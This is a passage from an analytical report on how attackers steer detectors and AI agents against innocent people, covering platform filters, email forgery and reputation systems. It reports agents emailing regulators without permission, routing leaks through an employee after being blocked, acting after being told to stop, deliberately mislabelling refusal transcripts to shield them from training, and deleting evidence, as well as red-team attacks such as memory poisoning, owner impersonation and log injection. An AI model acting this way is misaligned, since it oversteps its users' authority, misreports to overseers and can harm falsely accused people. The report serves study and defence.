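The best-known test of whether a model will alert the authorities comes from the system card, a kind of safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers deployed the model as an assistant in a fictional pharmaceutical company and told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. While answering a loosely related question, the model found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the simulated user could intervene, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica.

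According to the system card, the model will "frequently" take very bold action under such instructions, and subtler instructions led to similar but less extreme behaviour. The card gives no rate for reports to the authorities. The nearest figure is from 414 audit conversations, where a classifier found 58 cases of Claude Opus 4 taking surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. Three other Claude models had between 36 and 45. These totals include drastic actions of any kind, so they don't show how often a model contacted a regulator.

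The testers had invented the drug, the memo and the patients' deaths. Every report in a test like this therefore relies on forged documents and describes a crime that never happened. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if users gave the model "incomplete or misleading information". But the testers controlled the instructions and everything else the model could see. A real attacker might be able to plant only one memo among thousands of genuine files, some of which would contradict it.

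Other companies' models behaved similarly. The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which gives a model evidence of pharmaceutical fraud and an email tool, then records whether it contacts the authorities or the press. The programmer Simon Willison tried the experiment on several models and concluded that "they pretty much all will", as Dubach reports in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*. Willison's trial was informal, so his remark is not a measured rate.

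Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied the causes more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), which staged many kinds of misconduct. Reporting varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the assigned task was harder or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An attacker would therefore do better against an agent with vague duties and moral instructions than against one with a demanding, well-defined job. The paper's definition of whistleblowing (reproduced in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes messages to a company's own compliance team as well as to government agencies and the media, so a high score on the test doesn't necessarily mean that a model often contacts the police.

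The most recent rates are low. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. They ran the scenario 20 times per model and counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so once each, and the other six never did. Three cases in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 36%, and zero cases with a rate of up to 16%.

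These figures can't show that models have become more cautious since 2025, because the scenario and the instructions were different. They also leave out cases where a model reports through a person. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors after the company's leaders had told it to drop the matter. When the system blocked the email, the model gave its evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her which outside channels she could use, and drafted the message she eventually posted. Disabling the agent's external email would not have prevented this, and if the evidence had been forged, a real person would have vouched for it.

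Lynch and colleagues also tested an agent that works on the laptop of a company founder, Marcus, who is closing his business and appears to be cheating his investors. One clue is a spreadsheet line recording a $35,000 transfer to him. In one run, GPT-5.5 secretly warned the investors, although he had told it to stop taking actions. Marcus falsely says the line came from a planning exercise. An innocent founder might say something very similar if a business partner had planted the line, and the agent would see the same spreadsheet.

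A model's verdict can also depend on its stated consequences. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite label, the error rate fell to 3.3%. The wrong labels protected the AI that had refused, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would condemn an innocent party for the same reason. Models from other companies made far fewer such mistakes, perhaps because the refusals all came from a Claude model.

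Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objects in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) that researchers using this method can build a scenario to produce a chosen result. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this, since they searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them against particular models. The objection is a strong reason not to use their rates to predict how models behave in ordinary offices, but it is weaker here because an attacker would also try different stories until one worked.

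### Agents that acted on false accusations

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, memory files and access to shared chat servers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that led an agent called Ash to act against other people.

In the first, a researcher who had no authority over Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. He later added a table of banned members with invented reasons, such as violence or breaches of privacy, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed several people from the server, including Shapira. The researcher had used poisoning to make a person's name the trigger in the agent's rules, much as VPN Gate had put innocent addresses on China's blocklist.

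Ash refused about half of the instructions that the researcher slipped into the document. The researcher then reworded the refused ones, sometimes guided by the reason Ash had given for refusing. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which could have let the researcher influence that agent too.

In the second attack, Shapira impersonated Ash's owner and said that a man called Haman Harasha was threatening him and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. She told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several people had asked Shapira about the message. In the exchange shown in *Agents of Chaos*, she also asked Ash to put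 the man on its ban list, and it replied that it was "acting immediately".

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, resisted a similar approach. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents suspected a trick, asked the account's holder whether the account was genuine, and took a yes as proof. They were right, but a real thief would also have said yes. They had also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them.

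Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Ash on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The difference may be due to the models or to the stories, because the researchers didn't try the same story on both models. Their case studies show that such attacks can work, but not how often. The set-up was also unusually exposed. The experiment depended on letting untrusted people talk to the agents directly, which the makers of OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, advise against.

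An agent may also attack someone without an outsider steering it. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Attackers can sometimes reach an agent without talking to it. Companies have begun to use agents that rely on logs to diagnose faults in their computer systems. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues pointed out in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) that outsiders can write part of those logs. When a server receives a faulty request, it often records some of the request's text along with the error. An attacker can therefore deliberately send faulty requests that contain a false explanation of the failure. The agent investigates the errors, finds the explanation and carries out the harmful "repair"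 it suggests.

Pasquini and colleagues aimed their attacks at the operator's own systems. To turn the agent on an innocent party, an attacker would have to use the false explanation to blame someone else, such as a customer whose address the agent could then block. The planted text need not contain an order. Much research on "prompt injection" concerns hidden commands that a model mistakes for its operator's instructions. A filter may catch some of those commands, but a false statement that a certain account caused the errors looks like ordinary evidence.

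Before the agent reads the log, the proposed defence removes text that outsiders could have written. It stopped the attacks in experiments without making the agent worse at its job, because the agent can usually diagnose a fault without that text. An agent that looks for fraud in a company's correspondence can't discard outsiders' text so easily.

### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

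No third party planted anything, and nobody was trying to get a suspect into trouble. The submission was marked as spam in the tip records and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

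The incident shows that an agent with ordinary web access can submit a tip accusing someone of a crime without being told to. It doesn't show that such a tip would lead to an investigation, since this one didn't get past the spam filter. An attacker could send an anonymous tip himself, but a company's agent would be more useful to him because it can write from a real company address and attach real documents alongside the forged one, without his name having to appear anywhere.

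### Should an agent report crimes at all?

Anthropic's answer for now is mostly no. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values the company tries to train into its models. It warns that Claude may face deception "designed to trigger harmful interventions", which is hard to recognise from a single conversation. It also notes that Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves and may lack context that would show a suspicious document to be innocent. Claude may also be unable to consult a colleague or wait a day before acting, as a person with the same worry could.

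Under the constitution, Claude should therefore have a strong prior towards conventional behaviour. The constitution sets a higher standard for unrequested actions than for requested ones, as people do for a financial adviser who moves a client's money unprompted. Claude also need not be the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the companies that use its models have their own safeguards. The constitution says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation could be right in principle, but that Claude should rule it out for now because its judgement isn't yet good enough.

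The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, since its choices work more like policies than individual decisions. A similar calculation shows how false reports can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one workplace in 10,000 contains a serious crime, and that an agent reports 90% of real crimes and wrongly reports 0.1% of innocent workplaces. Across a million workplaces, it would send 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one report in twelve would be right. The 0.1% covers only honest misunderstandings. Someone who forges good evidence against a chosen victim can expect a success rate closer to 90%.

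OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, take a similar position. Lynch and colleagues quote a passage that forbids a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". They add that Google has published no comparable document for Gemini. They find Claude's constitution less clear about their own scenario, because it also lists hiding risks from the public among the illegitimate uses of power that Claude should not assist.

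A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in the essay *AIs as Whistleblowers*, still reported some whistleblowing in tests where an organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic called this unintended and advised against giving its models powerful tools where they would also see apparent evidence of "high-stakes institutional wrongdoing". Customers may find this advice hard to follow, since any outsider can email a company something that looks like such evidence.

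*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues the opposite in the case of AI companies. As AI takes over more of their research, employees may no longer know enough about the work to notice a theft or a broken safety rule, and those who do notice risk their careers by reporting it. In the essay's example, an agent speeding up training software discovers that an outside account can reach unreleased models, then finds that its own user opened the access and switched off the alarms. If the agent can only refuse to continue or raise the matter with that user, the theft goes ahead.

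There is also evidence that some models will help conceal a crime. In the founder scenario, Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and DeepSeek V4 in all 20. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a more violent scenario in which a chief executive harms an employee who planned to report fraud, then tells an agent to delete the messages. Some agents recognised the crime and still deleted the messages.

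That paper classes a call for help as the ideal response and a refusal as neutral. This ranking makes sense if the employee really is in danger, but an attacker could forge the same messages, and an agent trained to meet the paper's ideal would then report an innocent executive to the police. The benefit of reporting therefore depends on how often such messages are real, and no one has measured that for agents at work.

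### Refusal, questions and internal channels

An agent that refuses to continue because of forged evidence does little damage, since the victim loses only some help and can use another tool or explain what happened. An attacker could still exploit this by planting alarming text wherever the victim's agent works, much as inserted text made safety filters reject harmless requests. If the crime is real, refusing keeps the agent from taking part, but the culprit can carry on without it.

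Raising the concern with the user is the quickest way to let an innocent person say that a memo is fake, but it also warns a guilty one. *AIs as Whistleblowers* therefore recommends that agents sometimes investigate in secret and keep their notes in a workspace that the user can't see. This would help against a real thief, but when the evidence is forged, it excludes the person most likely to spot the forgery. The essay acknowledges that bad actors could fabricate evidence or use the reporting channel to ruin a colleague's career, and it suggests acting on AI reports as little as possible until their reliability is known.

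Internal channels put a human investigator between the accusation and the sanction. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, written for people who run such channels, asks why Claude Opus 4 went to the FDA before trying the fictional company's hotline. The testers may not have given the model a hotline to use. Providing one may make a difference, since Agrawal and colleagues found that clear alternatives reduce whistleblowing.

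Slavkovik and colleagues propose a formal version of this, with the firm's compliance office as the first step, an independent auditor as the second and a regulator as the third. They reject "random snitching" to authorities or on social media. In their scheme, a message about the company that made or deployed the agent counts as protected whistleblowing if

authorised channel AND privileged access AND serious allegation AND consistent evidence AND correct step

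An urgent case can skip the first step, and a report can move up if the compliance office fails to act. The scheme doesn't cover accusations against the user, which Slavkovik and colleagues treat as a question of when to break confidentiality.

A claim passes the test for consistent evidence if it is coherent and no reliable records contradict it, so a careful forger could pass. The main protection is that a passing report only opens an investigation, in which someone can interview the accused and check records the agent never had. The exception for urgent cases is a weak point, since an attacker can easily make a story urgent, as Shapira did with Ash.

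Internal channels also fail when the people in charge are the culprits, as they were in both the pharmaceutical test and the misleading safety result. Human whistleblowers have the same problem, and laws in many countries protect them when they report outside their organization. AI agents have no such protection, and it isn't clear who would answer for a false report. Lynch raised the question of responsibility in the case of the employee whom Claude had coached, telling The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was hard to claim "the person who leaked had all the agency here".

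Radical Compliance also asks whether a company should treat an agent's message as a report from an employee or as an alert from monitoring software. Treating it as an alert is safer for a framed employee, because compliance staff expect alerts to be wrong quite often and look for a second source before acting. A fluent letter citing dates, memos and patient numbers may seem to them to come from a witness.

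## What must an attacker know and spend, and does secrecy help?

Someone who plants a forged memo for an AI agent doesn't need to know how the agent works, because anyone can guess roughly what evidence of a crime looks like. The triggers of narrower systems are harder to guess. To use a picture filter against somebody, an attacker has to know which pictures it flags. Operators usually keep that secret, and often defend the secrecy as a security measure. How well it protects potential victims depends on how else an attacker could learn the triggers and how much they would have to spend to do it.

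### Five ways to learn a trigger

An attacker can find a working trigger by reading the published rules, examining a copy of the system, practising on a similar one, watching whom the system punishes, or testing it directly. These methods are listed roughly from least to most effort.

Most of the documented attacks needed little more than the published rules, which are free to read. YouTube publishes the number of copyright strikes that will close a channel, and anyone can read the South Korean law under which a fraud report freezes a bank account. These rules have to be public, because people can't obey a rule or use a complaints procedure that they don't know about.

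The next cheapest source is a copy of the system that the attacker can run at home, as Zhang and colleagues did with Meta's published filter. The operator never sees these trials, so a failed one uses only computing time. Antivirus programs used to give attackers almost the same opportunity. Companies kept their signatures (the patterns that identify known malware) secret, but sold the scanner to anyone. In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues altered nearly 10,000 malware samples piece by piece and rescanned them to see which changes stopped the alarm. They checked the method on ClamAV, whose signatures are public, and three quarters of the patterns they recovered differed from the originals by 4% or less.

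They then inserted patterns recovered from ClamAV and four commercial scanners into harmless Windows programs such as Calculator. On average, 68% of the insertions set off the scanner, with rates ranging from 23% to 95% depending on the product. In one scenario, text in a single email led a scanner to quarantine or delete the recipient's whole inbox. These results show that secrecy protects a rule poorly if the attacker can test it in private for as long as they like. The results are ten years old, so they don't show how today's products would behave.

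An attacker who can't get a copy of the system may be able to use a similar one. The adversarial pictures that Jia and colleagues made on open models fooled six commercial models in 75% of cases, while three earlier methods had managed 0.6%, 35% and 59% on the same six. The attacks improved without any leak of the models' weights, so keeping the weights secret protected less than before. In *S⁴ST* (2024), pictures made on a single open model got commercial image-labelling services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu to return the attacker's chosen label in 70% of cases. Pictures made on several models did so in 92%, though the test used only five labels.

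Practising on a similar system works less well when companies write their rules separately. Wressnegger and colleagues found that only about 5% of the antivirus signatures they recovered fully overlapped with another company's, so a trigger for one scanner would usually not have set off another.

An attacker can watch whom a system punishes for free, but has to guess the reason. Discord's users worked out that pictures of grids were risky, and VPN Gate's developers observed what China's firewall blocked to learn how it found their relays. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions that volunteers in Germany asked people to donate their credit records to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

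### What it costs to test the real system

Testing the live system gives the most reliable answer, but any test that sets off the alarm may cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count two kinds of query:

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

A flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, according to a guess based on the rules that Facebook and Twitter published at the time. Older attacks did not account for this difference, and at least half of their queries were flagged.

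The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With 1,000 floors, always dropping from the middle of the remaining range takes about ten drops but breaks about five eggs. Climbing one floor at a time may take 1,000 drops but breaks only one egg. With two eggs, you can climb about 32 floors at a time until the first one breaks, then go back and check that stretch floor by floor, which takes at most about 63 drops. An attacker looking for the point where a filter changes its decision can likewise make more queries in order to have fewer of them flagged.

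Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on a commercial filter for sexual images. The older attack needed 225 queries per picture, of which 172 were flagged. Theirs needed 311, of which only 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta did then, the attacker would use up about 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. These account figures are estimates, because the service they tested sells image checks and doesn't penalize customers for sending pictures that get flagged. The alterations to the pictures were also large enough to notice.

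Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, have since developed searches that balance the two costs instead of only avoiding flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) questions whether such attacks are practical, since even a few hundred flagged queries would be enough to alert a defender. But an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Some defences deliberately worsen a model's answers so that rivals can't copy the model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines one and finds that attackers can largely get round it by asking more often. An operator can't easily forbid this, because honest users who get a bad answer also ask again.

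All this work concerns attackers who want to get something past a filter or copy a model. In steering, the attacker wants the flags to fall on the victim. The attacker still loses accounts while rehearsing, unless they rehearse on the victim's account. Many attackers don't need to search for a trigger, because an intruder who wants an account closed can post something plainly forbidden.

### Does it help to make the system unpredictable?

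An operator could also make its decisions partly random, so that attackers learn less from each test. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reports that adding randomness both when training a model and when using it made detectors of network intrusions and spam harder to evade. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes random answers to mislead anyone probing the system.

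Randomness helps attackers who keep trying, as when each new complaint about a post goes to a different reviewer. If a filter randomly flags a planted file 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 97% chance of setting it off at least once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They took three randomised defences for image classifiers and fixed the random choices in advance. Two of them resisted attacks about as well as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but recovered fully when the defence rotated among just three fixed patterns of noise.

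Randomness may not stop a well-prepared attacker's first attempt either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often find an input that works across a moderate number of random choices and will then work on new ones too. The printed turtle fooled a classifier from many angles in the same way.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness can hinder attackers who know only a system's decisions. They also assume that attackers can retry easily and safely. That is often false for an evader who loses an account with each flag, but it is more often true of steering, because a planted file that fails to set off the alarm usually attracts no attention. Randomness may therefore make a trigger harder to find, but it also gives an attacker with an imperfect trigger more chances to make it work.

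### Secret rules and the people they accuse

Cryptographers settled a similar argument long ago. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures its design, so that only the key must be secret. Users can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may take years.

Enforcement systems rarely have anything like a cryptographic key, which can be replaced if it leaks. An operator can move a threshold, or replace a secret second check such as the one Apple planned for its picture matching, but can't change what stolen money or a pirated film looks like. Designs do leak, as Apple's first hash did. Moritz Hardt and others warned in an earlier paper, which Ghalme and colleagues quote, that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" because outsiders can often learn a rule from its results.

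Secrecy also hurts the people a system wrongly accuses. Google won't tell a publisher expelled from AdSense when the invalid clicks happened, so the publisher can't show that they were asleep at the time. The victim also has only one outcome to learn from, while an attacker can compare outcomes across a dozen accounts.

A secret rule can even make the operator's own decisions worse. Ghalme and colleagues imagine a bank whose applicants adjust their finances to qualify for a loan. The bank has designed its rule f to allow for such adjustments, but it keeps f secret, so applicants respond to a guess, f̂, based on what happened to people they know. The "price of opacity" is the extra error this causes:

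price of opacity = error(f, when applicants respond to f̂) − error(f, when applicants respond to f)

They simulated this with 20,222 real loan records from Prosper, an American lending site. When applicants had few examples to learn from, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but almost everyone she knew had been refused, so she changed her details and was refused too. Secrecy can also help the bank by lowering its error rate. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), which reviews this research, adds that people can get worse decisions because their group has seen fewer past decisions.

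The simulation is good evidence that secrecy can harm honest applicants, but it doesn't show that openness is safe, because everyone in it changes only their own record. An open rule would help an attacker who wants to spoil someone else's record as much as it helps an applicant who wants to improve their own.

The law often limits how much an operator can hide. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, and whether it used automation, but it doesn't have to reveal its thresholds. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer in Austria, who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used their data. A company that claims this would expose a trade secret must show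 the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The law can also require secrecy. American banks, for example, may not tell a customer that they have reported the customer for suspicious transactions.

An operator can keep its thresholds and secondary checks private and still tell an accused person what it detected, when, and on which account. Attackers would learn something from these explanations, but they would have to lose an account for each one. That risk seems acceptable because the explanations give victims something to dispute. Complete secrecy would do little against the copyright scams or the frozen Korean accounts, since their triggers are already widely known.

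### The damage ratio

Learning a trigger is only one of the expenses that count towards the damage ratio. The idea of dividing the victim's loss by the attacker's spending comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who calls the result the "griefing factor". In *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018), a system has a griefing factor of N if an attacker can lose $1 to make the other participants lose $N. If the attacker loses nothing or makes a profit, the factor is infinite. The damage ratio counts only the victim's loss, not the losses of all the other participants.

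His main example is close to steering. Ethereum now relies on validators, who deposit money and earn rewards for signing messages that keep the shared record up to date. A group that controls most of the deposits can leave out another validator's messages, so that the victim appears to be absent and earns nothing. In the simplest design, the attackers lose nothing by doing this.

Buterin's remedy is to reduce everybody's reward when messages are missing. Suppose that 100 validators share $100 per round and each receives 1% less for every missing message. Buterin assumes for simplicity that half of the validators are enough for an attack. If attackers control 50 validators and silence one other, they lose 50 cents, the victim loses $1, and the 49 bystanders lose 49 cents between them. The griefing factor falls from infinite to 1.49 / 0.50, or about 3. But bystanders lose money in an attack,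 and everyone also loses money when a validator's computer breaks down by accident.

Such penalties can only go so far. Suppose a system records the same missing message whether A silenced B or B deliberately went offline to hurt A, and it takes a dollars from A and b dollars from B. The damage ratio is b/a if A was guilty and a/b if B was. These ratios always multiply to 1, so the system can make it more expensive for A to frame B only by making it cheaper for B to frame A. Improving on that requires evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

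Outside blockchains, nobody sets these figures by formula, but it helps to split up the spending. If learning the trigger costs F and the attacker uses it on n victims, at c each, then the expected damage ratio is

(p × L) / (F/n + c)

where p is the chance that the sanction falls on a victim and L is what that victim then loses. Suppose that learning the trigger costs $600, each attack costs $2 and works half the time, and a ban costs the victim $1,000. Someone with a single enemy spends $602 to cause an expected loss of $500, a ratio of 0.8. A business that sells bans and has 100 targets spends $8 on each, and the ratio is about 63.

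Secrecy raises the fixed cost F but not c, the cost of each attack. It may therefore deter a person with one grudge, but it hardly affects a professional who can spread F over many victims. The cost c can be tiny, as it was for the forged packets that Bock and colleagues sent through national filters. A penalty would raise c if attackers expected to be caught.

Extortionists care less about the damage ratio than about profit, since the ransom may more than repay what they spent. The ratio is most useful for predicting attacks made out of spite. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* studies games in which players differ in how much they will sacrifice to hurt someone else. A person who would never pay $100 to cost a rival $100 might pay $1 to do the same damage, so a high ratio is likely to attract people who would otherwise not attack.

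### Slander in reputation systems

Researchers on reputation systems studied this problem well before the current platform cases. Such a system combines many people's ratings into a score that strangers use to decide whom to trust, such as which sellers on an auction site or which computers in a file-sharing network. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, uses "slandering" to mean giving false negative feedback that lowers somebody else's score, and distinguishes it from self-promotion, in which attackers raise their own.

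One false rating usually does little, so slanderers tend to work in groups or create many identities. They do best where the system doesn't check that a rating comes from a real transaction, and where a few bad ratings can sharply lower a score. Making the score less sensitive to bad ratings protects honest people, but it also lets real cheats get away with more before their scores fall.

A simple example shows the trade-off. A site suspends sellers when their share of positive ratings drops below τ. A seller with g positive ratings and no negative ones falls below that line after k false ratings if

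k > g × (1 − τ) / τ

If a seller has 50 positive ratings and the site acts when fewer than 95% of ratings are positive, three false negative ratings are enough to trigger it. With a limit of 80% it takes 13, but a swindler with the same record could then cheat a dozen customers before the site acted. Requiring a purchase before each rating makes false ratings more expensive without letting the swindler cheat more people. If each rating costs $20, the slanderer's bill at the 95% limit rises from almost nothing to $60.

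Such a charge works less well against a slanderer who expects to gain a rival's customers. Hoffman and colleagues also note that if a group's members otherwise behave honestly, it may be hard to tell their slander from a bad reputation the victim deserved.

### Why ordinary tests miss planted triggers

Operators judge a detector by testing it on examples they have collected, but it can do well on that test even when most of the people it punishes are innocent. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

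A platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to violators. Its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. That gives 95 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so precision is 95 / 195, or 49%.

Now an attacker plants triggers on 200 innocent accounts, and 95% of the triggers work. The platform flags another 190 innocent accounts, and precision falls to 95 / 385, or 25%. If the operator reruns its test on the old examples, it will get the same results, because the detector hasn't changed and the examples contain no planted triggers.

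The operator decides to require a second feature before it flags anyone. In its data, 90% of the violators it catches have this feature, but only 1% of the innocent people it wrongly flags do. Without an attacker, this looks like an excellent change. The detector now catches 85.5 violators on average instead of 95, but flags only one innocent account, and precision rises to 99%. What happens under attack depends on d, the share of the 190 planted cases that also show the second feature:

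precision = 85.5 / (85.5 + 1 + 190 × d)

| Situation | Violators flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, no planting | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| One feature, 200 accounts planted | 95 | 290 | 25% |
| Two features, no planting | 85.5 | 1 | 99% |
| Two features, second appears on 5% of planted cases | 85.5 | 10.5 | 89% |
| Two features, attacker plants the second 90% of the time | 85.5 | 172 | 33% |

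The change defeats most of the attack if the second feature appears on only 5% of the planted cases, but if the attacker can plant it 90% of the time, two out of three flagged accounts still belong to innocent people. Precision stays above 50% only while d, the share of planted cases with the second feature, is below about 44%. The operator can't learn d from its ordinary data, because d depends on what an attacker can do.

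So honest users must rarely show both features, and the second must also be separately hard to plant. Suppose a bank's first feature is money from a known fraudster and its second is a suspicious message attached to the payment. Few honest customers will have both, but the person who sends the money also writes the message, so d is close to 100%. If the second feature is instead that the customer quickly passes the money on, an attacker has to get into the account or talk its owner into making the transfer.

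## Which design choices blunt steering, and what does each cost?

An operator can protect bystanders by requiring a second feature that is hard to plant, checking where a signal came from, punishing fewer things, punishing more slowly, or making false accusations riskier. Each of these stops only some attackers, and several also help the people the system is meant to catch.

### Checking who sent the signal

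In January 1997 Joe Doll, who ran the free web host joes.com, took down a customer's page after the customer advertised it with spam. The customer threatened to send a million emails in revenge. Soon afterwards a flood of deliberately provocative spam went out under Doll's name. An account posted to NANOG (1997), a mailing list for network operators, describes repeated waves of retaliation by angry recipients. People began to call this kind of forgery a "joe job". In 2003 some mail administrators blocked all mail from an innocent company's domain after a similar forgery, according to a message in NANOG's *what to do about joe-jobs?* (2003).

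The forgery was easy because a sender can write any return address on an email. Most large mail services now check the address with DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard from 2007. The sending domain signs each message with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, so the receiver can confirm that the domain signed that text. A related standard, DMARC, lets a domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails such checks.

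Since February 2024 Gmail has required authentication from anyone who sends it 5,000 or more messages a day, as Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains. Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a fall of 65%, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The rule makes a crude joe job much harder, but the fall doesn't measure how many forgeries it stopped, because much unauthenticated mail came from honest senders who had set up their servers badly. The rule burdens those senders, as well as people who use mailing lists, which often edit a message and so break its signature.

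A valid signature can also hurt the signer. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) describes how a spammer opens an account with a respected mail provider and sends himself one spam message, which the provider signs. The signature covers the text but not the delivery address, so the spammer can send the same signed message to millions of people. Receivers' filters eventually lower the provider's reputation, and its honest customers' mail starts going to spam folders.

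Most spammers who replay signed mail do it to exploit the provider's good reputation, and the harm to the provider is a side effect. Someone with a grudge against the provider could use replay to cause that harm deliberately. The signature strengthens the false accusation, because receivers treat signed mail as reliable evidence about the signer. DKIM's designers considered replay a hypothetical concern, but it has since become common.

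Each possible fix for replay has a drawback. Making the signature cover the delivery address would stop replay but also break ordinary forwarding. Receivers could count how often they see the same signature, but a busy mailing list looks much like a replay. Signatures could expire sooner, but spammers work quickly. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) proposes that every server sign both where a message came from and where it is going next. Bounce messages would travel back only along that path, so forging someone's address would no longer flood them with bounces. But many servers would have to adopt the standard first, and Chuang and colleagues call the time needed to change all of the world's email "essentially infinite".

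Satellite navigation gained a similar check in July 2025, when Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, began adding authentication to its public navigation data. Each satellite sends a short code with its data and reveals the key needed to verify the code only later, when it is too late for a forger to use it. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that can use this service, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

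The Service Centre says the service doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. A receiver computes its position from when signals arrive, but the code authenticates only their contents, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly late can still shift the computed position, much as the British did with German radio beacons in 1941. Galileo is preparing another service that will authenticate the timing signal. For now, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rules out uses that affect human safety unless certified systems supplement the service.

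Authentication stops an attacker from choosing where a drone goes, but even perfect authentication would not have kept every Ukrainian drone out of the Baltic states. A drone that rejects a counterfeit position still lacks its real one, so it may drift across a border as it would under jamming.

It also does nothing to stop planting. The person who impersonated Bungie's copyright agent wrote from real Gmail accounts with names that looked like the agent's, so every message could have carried a valid Google signature.

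### Punishing only what the accused has signed

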